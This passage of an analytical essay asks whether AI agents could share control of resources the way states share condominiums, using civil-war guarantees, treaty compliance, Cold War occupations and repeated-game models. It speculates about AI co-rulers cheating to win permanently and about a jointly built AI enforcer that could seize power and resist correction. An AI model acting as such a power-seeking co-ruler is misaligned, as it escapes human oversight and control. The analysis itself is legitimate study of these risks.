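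A study's end date can also mislead. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, discusses an essay on Chilean inflation by the economist Albert Hirschman, who expected competing groups to learn eventually that pushing up prices was futile. His figures ended in 1961, just after inflation had fallen from 33 per cent to 5 and then risen to 10. Figures up to 1972 show no sign that anyone had learned this. Similarly, a 1962 survey of power-sharing could have listed Cyprus among the arrangements still working.

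### Agreements that were easy to keep

Even a complete record would include only the agreements that rivals chose to make. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this problem about treaties in general. Other scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. In response, Downs and colleagues described a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts and finds no difference, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

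States can also choose treaties that are easier to keep. Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two states begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one state cheats, it gains for a while, and then its partner suspends the treaty to punish it. A cut of 5 per cent holds if the suspension lasts for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. If states value each period at 95 per cent of the one before, no cut above about 37 per cent can hold, even if the suspension lasts forever.

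The history of arms control fits this fairly well. SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, so neither side had much reason to cheat. The Washington naval treaty, which the great powers signed after the First World War, was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was almost twice as heavy as Japan had announced. Downs and colleagues admit that changes in technology, prices and ideas have increased cooperation more than enforcement has, but governments do not know how to produce such changes on demand.

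RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes a similar selection in the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. States adopted the instruments they were willing to accept, even though more foolproof ones were available.

Shared sovereignty seems especially prone to selection bias. Rivals have tended to share places where little was at stake, which is probably why so many of today's condominiums have no inhabitants. AI agents that depended on the same data centres might need a far-reaching agreement from the start, so the record is a better guide to how they would share something minor, such as spare computing capacity.

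Researchers can add a selection effect of their own by studying only successes. Geddes gives an example from development economics. Scholars had noticed that the governments of a few fast-growing countries, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, all kept tight control over workers, and many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth within East Asia, but 7 per cent in the full sample, where the relationship was slightly negative.

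She then tested part of the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution, which relied mainly on France, Russia and China and gave an important role to foreign military threats. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the kinds of villages and landowners that the theory required. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the following twenty years, and only one, in Bolivia, that led to a revolution. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. Because her measures were rough, Geddes does not claim to have refuted either theory, but both looked weaker once the sample included cases with a different outcome.

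Small size is not enough to make shared sovereignty last, though a reader who studied only Pheasant Island, the Moselle and Andorra might think it is. South Africa and Namibia's joint administration of Walvis Bay, a small enclave, lasted two years. It ended peacefully when Namibia took over, so it does not show that small arrangements break down.

### Supports that come together

With a full list of successes and failures, one would still have to work out how much each support contributed. In another invented example, ten arrangements have a guarantor and low stakes, and eight of them last. Ten others have neither, and three last. The guarantor, the low stakes, or both could account for the 50-percentage-point difference in success rates. Separating their effects would require cases with a guarantor and high stakes, and cases with low stakes and no guarantor.

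Pheasant Island has low stakes and no guarantor, while Cyprus after 1960 had high stakes and three guarantors on paper. There are too few cases of each kind to compare, and they differ in many other ways. Other factors also complicate the evidence from arms control. The START agreement between Washington and Moscow cut nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement. This is weaker evidence than it appears that deep cooperation can work without enforcement, because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. Downs and colleagues doubt that Moscow's earlier behaviour shows what it would have done without the treaty.

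Turnover among rulers and slow shifts in power are even harder to assess because they hardly vary. Every human co-ruler eventually dies or leaves office, and none could multiply their strength tenfold in a few weeks. Four supports, each either present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, but if two are always present, history can include at most four of those combinations. No known case lacks all four supports, which is the situation AI agents might face.

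This gap is a problem for both optimists and pessimists. Any one support might be enough, in which case human arrangements could lose three without much harm and still collapse on losing the last. Or turnover might never have helped, in which case AI agents would lose nothing by running indefinitely. The record is compatible with either possibility, so people who think AI agents lack these supports cannot use it alone to show that the lack would be fatal.

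### The dispute over reference classes

Condominiums are not the only past cases that resemble AI agents sharing control. Other reference classes give different forecasts.

| Reference class | Why it might fit | Forecast | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condominiums | Rivals hold final authority together | Mixed, with some very long successes | Most involve places the rivals could afford to share |
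| Civil-war settlements | Armed rivals must live under one authority | Depends heavily on whether outsiders enforce the terms | There may be no outsider stronger than the AI agents |
| Great-power treaties | No court stands above the parties | Good for modest promises, worse for demanding ones | Each power keeps its own territory and army |
| Conquest by stronger societies | One side has far better technology | Very bad for the weaker side | Fits only if one agent gains a decisive advantage |

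The choice matters even within the first row, where two reasonable exclusions together halve the forecast. Of the 32 dated condominiums that began at least fifty years ago, including those that still exist, half reached their fiftieth year. Leaving out those that began before 1700, because short ones from that period may have gone unrecorded, lowers the figure to 10 out of 26, or 38 per cent. Leaving out uninhabited places as well, because AI agents would be sharing something they use, lowers it to 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent.

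Psychologists use "outside view" to mean forecasting from the statistics of similar cases while ignoring the details of the case at hand. In debates about AI, people also use the phrase for much else, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. Reference-class forecasting has a good record in experiments, and critics of the phrase worry that people will trust looser methods because of that record. They would prefer people to name the method they are using. Under one strict test, past cases form a reference class only if the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other, and any looser comparison is an analogy.

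AI co-rulers would fail that test. Condominiums vary widely in size and legal form, but mortal humans have run all of them. Defenders of a broader use of past cases reply that the difference is one of degree, since even a forecast of next year from the last ten assumes that next year will be similar. They also think that most people pay too little attention to past cases. Both sides have a point, but the percentages above are too fragile to use as the starting probability for a forecast and are best treated as part of an analogy.

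Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reports the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to try more than one reference class and think harder if they disagree. Here they disagree sharply, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how equal the parties are and who could punish a breach. Studying more history will not answer those questions for AI agents.

Leaders facing a crisis rarely go through several classes in this way. In *Analogies at War*, Khong argues that the American officials who decided to intervene in Vietnam in 1965 used historical analogies to think through the problem as well as to justify their decisions. According to Khong, comparisons with Munich and Korea encouraged intervention, although Korea also suggested limits to it. France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu was a warning against it. The advice therefore depended on which precedent an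 official had in mind. In *Parallels, prescience and the past*, Mumford argues that politicians since the start of the "War on Terror" have increasingly picked analogies to serve an ideology.

The same thing could happen with AI. A RAND report comparing AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering notes that people already use analogies to justify their proposals for governing AI. *Analysis of key AI analogies* covers seven comparisons, finds no close precedent and warns that relying on a single analogy leads to overconfidence. People who cite Andorra as grounds for optimism, or the conquest of the Americas as grounds for pessimism, may have chosen the example to fit a conclusion they already held.

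### When a mechanism can carry over

Defenders of historical comparison can reply that they need to borrow only a mechanism, a chain of causes that explains why something happened, and not a success rate. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the uses did not require the two technologies to be very similar. Nuclear history supplied concepts for describing rivalry, examples of what to avoid, and evidence that governments had once taken radical proposals seriously. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise defends historical comparison as a way to learn which actors were involved and what incentives they had.

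Hatz gives the example of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One explanation for the Soviet refusal is that Moscow thought the plan would preserve American dominance. A single failure is not enough to estimate how often such plans fail, but it can suggest why one might fail. The same concern could easily apply to an AI agent that is asked to accept terms while its rival is ahead.

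A success rate from past cases applies to a new one only if the new case resembles them in everything that strongly affects the outcome. A mechanism has to meet a narrower condition, which is that every step holds in the new setting and nothing new there blocks it. For example, the retaliation argument drawn from Thompson's model has four steps: the partner notices a breach, it can still respond, the cheat loses more from the response than it gained, and the cheat cares about that future loss. One can ask whether each step would hold for any two AI agents.

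Some mechanisms fail this check. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that controls on nuclear technology work partly because the technology depends on scarce raw materials found in a few places. Anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it, so controls on trained models cannot rely on the same scarcity. A mechanism that relied on an ambitious ruler growing old would also fail for an agent that does not age.

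A historical lesson also needs evidence that its mechanism operated in the past, and for many lessons that evidence is weak. Scholars who thought that repressing workers helped growth had several plausible mechanisms, such as attracting foreign investment and keeping exports cheap, but the pattern they were explaining largely disappeared when Geddes looked at more countries. In her view, close studies of a few successes are good for suggesting causes but cannot test them.

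Better evidence comes from cases where one condition changed while most others stayed the same. Between 1954 and 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit many times over. New rules then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and nearly all tanker owners complied. The industry and its incentive to save money had not changed, so the new rules probably made the difference. But the rules also made violations easier to see, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

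Even a sound mechanism supports only a conditional forecast, such as that AI co-rulers would keep an agreement if each could detect and punish a breach. It does not show how likely that condition is to be met. If each of the four steps in the retaliation example had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold only 41 per cent of the time. The actual probabilities would have to come from evidence about AI systems.

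## Whether joint rule can last without a stronger outsider

Political scientists have collected a good deal of statistical evidence on outside guarantors, mainly to explain why civil wars so rarely end by negotiation. Factions that make peace after a civil war must live under one government, so their settlements resemble shared sovereignty more closely than most treaties do.

### Guarantees in civil wars

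Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Negotiation ended 55 per cent of wars between states in that period but only 20 per cent of civil wars. Walter attributed the difference to the commitment problem, rather than to the ethnic hatred, poor mediation or indivisible stakes that other scholars had blamed. To settle a civil war, both sides must disband their armies and merge into one state, so they lose the means of enforcing the deal just when they most need it.

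Walter counted a settlement as a success only if the combatants had really bargained over it and it ended the war for at least five years. A guarantee meant an outside power's promise to protect the parties while they carried out the treaty. Guarantees ranged in strength from a leader's public promise to those involving at least 10,000 soldiers.

| Civil wars, 1940–1990 | Settlement lasted | One side won outright |
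|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Serious talks, no guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No serious talks | 0 | 24 |

The correlation between guarantees and settlement is 0.84 for all 41 wars and 0.78 for the 17 with serious talks, where 1 would mean that the two always went together. Eight of those 17 wars were settled, including all six with guarantees. If guarantees had made no difference, the chance of all six being among the eight would have been about 1 in 440.

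The rival explanations were much weaker predictors. Long and deadly wars were somewhat more likely to end in a settlement, but not among the wars with talks, so heavy losses seem to lead the sides to negotiate without helping them to agree. Ethnic division, mediation and the ease of dividing the country had no clear connection with the outcome. Apart from guarantees, only a military stalemate still predicted success once talks had begun (a correlation of 0.49). Walter suggests that a stalemate reassures both sides because neither can easily overrun the other.

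Walter argues that the parties often settled their political disputes first and then got stuck on security. This is a response to the objection that outside powers might offer guarantees only where peace is already likely. Robert Mugabe, a rebel leader in Rhodesia, said he would rather control the army and let his opponent hold every seat in parliament than the reverse. His side signed a settlement in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers.

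The perfect record of guarantees also depends on how Walter classified two wars. She counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. She counts Chad as a war without a guarantee, although three African states promised a peacekeeping force in 1979. The force did not arrive on schedule, and the war resumed. If both count as failed guarantees, 5 of 7 guaranteed settlements lasted, compared with 2 of 10 attempts without a guarantee. The gap is still large, but a guarantee no longer seems almost certain to bring peace. Cyprus, which had three guarantors on paper, also suggests that a guarantee may not be enough.

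Walter argues that an outsider's guarantee is credible only if the outsider has its own reason to care, has enough force to punish either side, and visibly signals that it will act, for example by placing troops where the fighters assemble. It does not have to be neutral. White Rhodesians thought Britain was on their side, and this seems to have made them more confident that they would be safe under majority rule.

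Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2002) extended the data to 1992 and separated the decisions to start talks, to compromise and to carry out the terms. It again found that civil wars rarely end by negotiation without active outside help. According to Walter, factions carry out a settlement when they are guaranteed both outside protection while they demobilise and a share of power in the first postwar government.

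### Power-sharing and peacekeepers

Good terms can partly make up for a weak guarantor. The weakest guarantee in the 1997 study was Emperor Haile Selassie's promise in 1972 to protect southern Sudanese rebels. It came with some of the most detailed terms of any settlement, including a southern regional government with its own tax revenue and a southern army command drawn equally from both sides. Lebanon's 1958 agreement, backed by 14,000 American troops, did little more than create a four-member cabinet. But terms were rarely enough on their own. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo an amnesty, a fair share of public jobs and mostly Ibo police in Ibo areas, but the Ibo still feared a massacre.

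The political scientists Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied power-sharing more directly in 2003, using duration models, which estimate how long peace lasts and what makes it more likely to end. According to *Mediated War and Civil War*, they found that peace may last longer when the parties put political, territorial, military and economic power-sharing into practice. AI agents could share power in similar ways, with votes on joint decisions, areas of their own, joint control of weapons and fixed shares of revenue. But the finding is weak evidence that power-sharing makes peace last, because the factions that carry out a power-sharing deal may be the ones that wanted peace anyway.

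Research on peacekeeping covers more cases. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna (2004) analysed civil conflicts between 1944 and 1997 and found that peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than 55 per cent. Because peacekeepers are not sent at random, she examined where they go and tried to control for how hard each peace was to keep. Columbia Magazine's *Pay for Peace* reports her estimate that peacekeeping missions since the end of the Cold War cut the chance of renewed fighting within five years of a ceasefire by 50 to 80 per cent.

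Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the quantitative research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They considered it settled that peacekeeping works and want scholars to study when and how it does. ADF's *Studies U.N. Missions Prove to Be Successful* (2023), an article in a military magazine about Africa, counts 16 peer-reviewed studies in which peacekeepers reduced civilian deaths, shortened conflicts and helped agreements last. It also quotes Howard's estimate that two-thirds of the missions completed since the Cold War succeeded.

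A success rate for completed missions leaves out the ones that never finish. In *Why Peacekeeping Does Not Promote Peace*, Jett, a former American ambassador, points out that half of the UN's twelve operations had been running for a combined three centuries with no solution in sight. He thinks most of the others face violent extremists whom peacekeepers can do little about. He mainly objects that peacekeepers do not resolve conflicts, which is compatible with Fortna's finding that they make renewed war less likely. Co-rulers might find it acceptable for a dispute to stay frozen for decades.

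Peacekeeping is also weaker evidence than it seems that joint rule needs a stronger outsider, because UN forces are often too small to defeat the armies around them. They can still make a surprise attack harder, reduce uncertainty about each side's intentions and stop an accident from growing into a war. Sensors or a neutral monitor might do some of these jobs for AI agents.

### How far civil wars resemble rivalry between the strongest

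In Walter's theory, civil-war factions need a guarantor because they have to disarm. States that make peace keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, so a broken promise leaves them roughly where they were before. The theory therefore does not imply that every agreement needs a guarantor.

The two settlements that lasted without a guarantee support this reading. In Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, the rivals had no organised armies of their own, so neither side could launch a surprise attack and neither had to go through a dangerous period of disarmament. Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives then split political posts equally and took turns holding the presidency. So domestic rivals can alternate in the highest office, though this sounds impractical for a monarchy.

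The more AI agents give up to share control, the more likely they are to need an outside enforcer. Two agents that kept separate data centres, power supplies and weapons, and shared authority only over some common resource, would be more like states and could punish a breach themselves. If they merged their hardware and handed over their weapons, they would be more like factions that disarm to end a civil war, and would find it harder to punish a breach.

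The parties in Rhodesia could turn to Britain, and those in Sudan to Ethiopia, but the most powerful agents in the world would have no stronger outsider to turn to. If there were more than two agents, the others might together be strong enough to punish one that cheated. But these guarantors would also be co-rulers, with their own interests in how the dispute ended.

### When great powers ruled together

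Great powers have shared control of other people's territory with no higher authority over them. In June 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France took supreme authority over Germany. Each power's commander ran one zone, and the four met as the Allied Control Council to decide matters that affected the whole country. The Council had to decide unanimously, and when it could not agree, each commander went on running his own zone as he liked.

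This rule made deadlock easy to tolerate. In autumn 1945 France blocked plans for central German administrations, and the zones developed separately. Britain and the United States merged the economies of their zones in 1947. The Soviet delegation walked out of the Council in March 1948, less than three years after it began work. In June the Western powers introduced a new currency, and the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin for almost eleven months. By the end of 1949 there were two German states.

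Some smaller arrangements survived the break. The four powers had agreed in writing in 1945 on three air corridors to Berlin, and the Soviet Union left them open during the blockade, so Western aircraft could supply the city. Closing them would probably have meant shooting at aircraft, a much more dangerous step than blocking a road. Officers from all four countries kept working in a joint air safety centre until 1990. The powers also took monthly turns guarding Spandau prison until its last inmate, Rudolf Hess, died in 1987. These tasks were narrow, and each power could easily see whether the others were doing their part.

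The same four powers did better in Austria. They allowed one Austrian government for the whole country, and in June 1946 they changed the veto so that most Austrian laws took effect after 31 days unless all four powers objected. One power could no longer block these laws alone. The occupation ended by agreement in 1955, when the four signed a treaty restoring Austrian independence and withdrew their troops. The voting rule doesn't fully explain this outcome, because Austria mattered less to the powers than Germany did, and its promise of neutrality made them more willing to leave. Still, AI co-rulers could copy the idea by deciding in advance what happens when they disagree.

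Germany, Britain and the United States were close to war over Samoa before they agreed to share control there. In March 1889, seven of their warships were in a standoff in Apia harbour when a cyclone wrecked or stranded six of them. Three months later the governments signed a treaty that recognised a Samoan king but gave much of the power to foreign officials. It also created a chief justice, whom the three powers would choose together, and required disputes over the throne to go to him instead of leading to war.

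When Samoa's king died in 1898, the chief justice, an American whom the powers had agreed on, awarded the throne to the king's young son. Germany's representatives favoured a rival, Mataafa, and nobody could make all the powers accept the ruling. Mataafa's supporters drove the new king's side out of Apia, and British and American ships shelled the area in March 1899. A joint commission stopped the fighting and abolished the kingship, and in December the powers partitioned the islands. Germany took the west and the United States the east, while Britain gave up its claim in exchange for concessions elsewhere.

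In both Germany and Samoa, joint rule broke down without a war between the co-rulers. One likely reason is that each power could fall back on its own zone or on territory elsewhere. The Soviet Union, for example, could leave the Control Council and remain a great power. AI agents that shared the data centres they ran on would have no such fallback. These cases also lasted only a few years or decades, and none was a clear condominium, so they are weak evidence about agreements meant to last indefinitely.

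### When an agreement enforces itself

Without a guarantor, co-rulers need a self-enforcing agreement. Suppose each co-ruler gets 3 in every round in which both keep the terms. A co-ruler that cheats gets 5 in that round, but the agreement then breaks down and it gets 1 in every later round. By the inequality from Thompson's model, a co-ruler does at least as well by keeping the terms if δ, the weight it gives to the next round, is at least 0.5.

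That result assumes that the partner can always retaliate. Now suppose that cheating has a probability q of winning permanently, in which case the cheater gets 5 in every round, worth 5/(1 − δ) in total. With probability 1 − q it fails to win and the agreement breaks down as before, so cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the terms is worth 3/(1 − δ). After multiplying everything by 1 − δ, the condition for keeping them is

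3 ≥ 5q + (1 − q)(5 − 4δ), or δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q).

| Chance that cheating wins permanently (q) | Lowest δ at which it pays to keep the terms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 or more | None |

At q = 0.5, the threshold reaches 1, which no co-ruler that values the present even slightly more than the future can meet. The 0.5 limit depends on these payoffs and would be lower if permanent victory were worth more than 5 a round.

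*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. The paper, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how the two countries might divide future resources before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. It suggests that both could grow at rates that kept their relative strength close to what they first agreed, with each retaliating if the other grew too fast. This arrangement could hold if each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

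The game can include all three. Suppose the partner notices cheating only after k rounds, and the cheater collects 5 in each of them. The condition becomes

δᵏ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5.

k measures how well the parties can observe each other, q how decisive a breach could be, and δ how patient they are. Strength in one cannot always make up for weakness in another. If δ is 0.95 and the partner notices a breach after one round, the agreement can survive a q of up to about 0.47. If the partner needs ten rounds, the limit drops to about 0.16. If it needs fourteen, a party gains by cheating even with no chance of winning permanently. Rapid AI progress could make slow detection more dangerous, because a month of undetected cheating might bring as much advantage as several years once did. A longer delay would probably raise q as well, since the cheater would have more time to build a lead.

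Forethought thinks the second condition depends on whether new technology favours attack or defence. Its example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Co-rulers might likewise preserve a way to disable each other's systems. In the game, this could lower q and make breakdown worse. If breakdown were worth −5 a round instead of 1, a very patient co-ruler would keep to the terms for any q up to almost 0.8. But the same threat would make a false alarm far more harmful, and false alarms are likely when the parties cannot observe each other well.

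Even when these conditions hold, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If A expects B to cheat next round, A has little reason to keep the terms now, however patient it is. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race for AI that can do most things people can do. In its single-round model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides sabotage each other. Adding repeated rounds made the rivalry worse, as did adding "wonder weapons". Repetition can support an agreement when cheating can be punished in later rounds, but it may have the opposite effect if an early advantage makes those rounds easier to win. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when the study added growing risks shared by both sides, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals.

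Nobody can estimate q with much confidence. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that a country that builds artificial general intelligence would not automatically dominate its rivals, because it would still have to turn that technology into wealth, power and influence. This suggests q might be lower than people fear. Another RAND report, on when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one, warns against both overreacting to a lead that will soon disappear and underestimating one that will last. A co-ruler acts on its own estimate of q, so a mistaken belief that it could win permanently might destroy a sound agreement.

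Forethought itself worries that balanced growth would be fragile, because one side might secretly collect the technology it needs to break away. Doing so would undermine observation and raise q.

### Building an enforcer together

Co-rulers that lack a guarantor might try to create one. The American states did something like this in the 1780s. Their first union could not levy taxes and had to ask the states for money and soldiers, so they replaced it with a federal government that could raise both. Defending the plan, James Madison estimated that a federal army could have at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, while the state militias had nearly half a million. An army that size would be too weak to conquer the states together, though it might still overpower one of them.

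Eleven American states seceded in 1860 and 1861 despite having joined a federation, and the federal government brought them back by winning a civil war. The original states had also fought Britain together and shared a language and similar laws, advantages that rival AI agents might lack. Even a successful federation ends shared sovereignty if final authority passes to the new government, because the former co-rulers become members under a single sovereign.

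The European Union relies less on force. Its members merged trade policy and competition rules, and many adopted a common currency, partly to become so dependent on one another that war would be hard to imagine. The Union has no army to send against a member that breaks the rules, but it can withhold money. When Poland refused to pay daily fines that the EU's court had imposed in 2021 over a coal mine, the European Commission deducted them from funds it owed Poland. AI agents could similarly place part of their income in joint custody and deduct fines from it. This works for disputes worth less than the sum held, but would hardly deter a co-ruler that expected to win everything. Europe also did not integrate entirely without a stronger outsider, because American troops and the NATO alliance protected most members during the process.

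Forethought describes a more concrete version of the optimists' jointly built AI enforcer, an impartial military that the United States and China would create together and AI systems would control. Two autonomous AI agents could try the same thing. Unlike an outside state, this enforcer would not lose interest after a few years or withdraw because of an election at home. American forces left Vietnam after the peace agreement there, and fighting soon resumed.

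A co-ruler could capture the enforcer. Forethought accepts that this risk has been a serious obstacle to any world police force, because control of a force strong enough to bind great powers would be extremely valuable. It replies that capture might matter far less if the parties designed the AI systems together and could make the systems' motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. Whether inspection could provide that assurance is a separate, difficult question. The parties would also have to guard against sabotage during design and against any party later gaining influence through whoever repairs and updates the systems.

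A weaker enforcer would be less dangerous if captured, but it would also protect less against unequal growth. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 40, and that strengths add together. An enforcer with a strength of 20 is weaker than either of them, but if A attacks, B and the enforcer together have 60 against A's 40. If A captures the enforcer, it has 60 against B's 40, a serious but perhaps not decisive advantage. With an enforcer of strength 100, the agreement could survive much faster growth by A, since A would need 140 to match the other two. But capturing this enforcer would give A 140 against B's 40.

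The repeated game gives a rough test of whether an enforcer is worth building. Suppose the enforcer makes an open grab for power hopeless, so that a cheater can win permanently only by capturing it. The chance that capture succeeds then replaces q. If that chance is 10 per cent, the enforcer would be a great improvement if an open grab would have had a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, but it would make matters worse if the grab would have had only a 5 per cent chance.

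An enforcer might also take power for itself. Syria's army entered Lebanon in 1976, backed that year's settlement and stayed until 2005, dominating the country's politics for much of that time. A jointly built AI enforcer with the wrong goals could likewise dominate its makers, and the more reliably it resisted tampering, the harder it would be to correct.

Building an enforcer is risky even if the finished enforcer would be trustworthy. Each co-ruler would have to hand over weapons, computing power or control of its own systems before the enforcer could protect it. Civil-war factions face this danger when they demobilise, and Walter doubts that gradual steps solve it, because each side knows it will eventually be unable to defend itself alone. She also found that factions felt safer when both sides kept weapons that the other could see. Co-rulers could likewise keep enough strength to retaliate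 while they built a small enforcer, but until it was working they would still depend on an agreement that enforced itself.

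## How large the stakes are and how fast they grow

A co-ruler has little reason to break an agreement, even one it could get away with breaking, when what it shares is small compared with what the co-rulers already have. This is true of Andorra and Pheasant Island, the two oldest of the five cases.

Andorra is less than a thousandth the size of mainland France, and Pheasant Island is about one 70-millionth the size of Spain. Owning all of either place would not make France or Spain noticeably richer or safer. Small size also makes a breach less alarming. If France seized Pheasant Island, Spain would be no weaker, so it could protest for years without having to fight.

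Andorra's other co-ruler, the bishop of Urgell, governs no other territory, so his half share is all the secular power he has. That gives him a strong reason to keep the agreement, and he has no army to break it with. France does have an army, but little reason to use it. Andorra's case suggests that shared sovereignty can last if the stakes are low for the stronger co-ruler, even when they are high for the weaker one.

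Low stakes did not protect Andorra's shared sovereignty from a wider conquest. Napoleon's empire absorbed Andorra in 1812 along with Catalonia, and the arrangement returned only after his defeat. Two AI agents might likewise share spare computing capacity without trouble for years, then lose the arrangement in a conflict over something else.

### Oil near borders

If high stakes make conflict more likely, neighbours should clash more often when one has something valuable that the other could seize. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013) tested this with oil in *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*. Using pairs of neighbouring countries from 1946 to 2001, they checked whether the yearly chance of a clash varied with how far each country's nearest oil or gas field lay from the other country. A clash meant anything from a blockade or a seizure of territory to full-scale war.

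Some countries are more aggressive than others. To allow for this, the study mainly compares each country's relations across its neighbours. It also adjusts for size, population, income, military strength, trade and alliances.

| Oil in a pair of neighbouring countries | Estimated chance of a clash in a given year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has oil | 3.1% |
| One country has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
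| Both have oil, one at the border and the other very far away | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at equal middling distances | 4.1% |
| Average for all pairs | 5.7% |

Oil at the border almost quadruples the risk of conflict, while oil very far from the border hardly raises it. Valuable resources seem to cause conflict mainly when a rival can reach them. The risk is also fairly low when both countries have oil at similar distances from the border, perhaps because each has as much to lose as to gain.

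The 2015 journal version reaches the same main conclusions, but the evidence has limits. Full-scale wars make up only 0.4 per cent of the observations, so the results mostly concern smaller clashes. The strictest test is whether relations between the same two countries worsened after an oil discovery. There were too few relevant discoveries to test this well, and most of the results lose statistical significance under this test. Caselli and colleagues also assume that the countries cannot bargain, so the study is evidence about why states want to fight, but not about how often a sharing agreement would have stopped them.

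Distance might protect an AI agent's assets much less than it protects oil fields. An army has to cross the ground between the border and the oil, whereas a cyberattack can reach a data centre on another continent. Almost everything an AI agent owned would then be as exposed as oil at the border. Equal exposure could still help, since two agents that could each disable the other's data centres would resemble the countries with oil at similar distances from the border.

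### Prizes that add to power

Some prizes, like the Golan Heights in Goldstein's comparison, also make their owner stronger in the next dispute. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory, where the share each holds determines its chance of winning a later war. In each period, state A proposes a division, and state B either accepts it or fights.

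In the model, B usually gives way, even though each concession makes the next harder to resist. Suppose a war would cost B twice what the whole territory yields in a year, both sides value next year at 90 per cent of this one, and they start with half the territory each. If territory had no effect on power, A could demand 70 per cent of the territory at once and would never get more. If instead each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, A takes only 2 percentage points a year, because B resists harder. But B never finds the next slice worth a war, so A keeps taking more, and after 25 years B has nothing left.

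How much B keeps depends on how much each extra piece of territory changes the odds. If small gains change the odds a lot, the side that starts out larger usually ends up with nearly everything, but if they change the odds little, concessions tend to stop near an equal division. Fearon shows that this holds for many ways of bargaining, not only when A makes all the offers.

Peace in this model requires the assumptions about risk and divisibility from Fearon's earlier model, and also that small concessions cause only small changes in power. A river can break this condition, because if state A gains a foothold on state B's bank, it may suddenly be able to conquer the rest of B's territory. B may then fight rather than give up the bank, because A cannot credibly promise to stop there.

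Patience can make this worse. In Thompson's model and in the repeated game, agents that cared more about the future were better partners. Here, though, a very patient B may refuse even a tiny concession if the parties cannot make it smaller, because B would be slightly weaker in every later year. If B refuses and A is strong enough to be unhappy with its present share, they go to war.

Control of Pheasant Island has no effect on whether France or Spain would win a war, but AI agents that divided computing capacity, electricity or factories would be dividing their future strength. Computing capacity can be split very finely, which makes it easier to agree on shares. However, there may be some amount that is just enough to build a far more capable successor, and near that threshold a small difference in shares could matter a great deal. It might therefore be safer for the agents to share things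 that do not add to their power, and to agree on fixed limits for those that do.

### Limiting what a loser can lose

Constitutions can reduce the stakes without shrinking the prize. A party that loses an election has to live under its rivals, and it may turn to a coup or secession if it fears they will ruin it. But Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. If they failed at a constant rate, only about 1 in 76 would last a century.

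*Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) developed a theory of why some constitutions survive and applied it to the early United States. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) summarises the theory. A lasting constitution lowers the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and powerful groups, draws lines clear enough for citizens to resist together when officials cross them, and can adapt to change. One American example is the clause that requires the government to pay for property it takes. The clause protected property, including slaves, and so reassured owners that an election could not take away everything they had.

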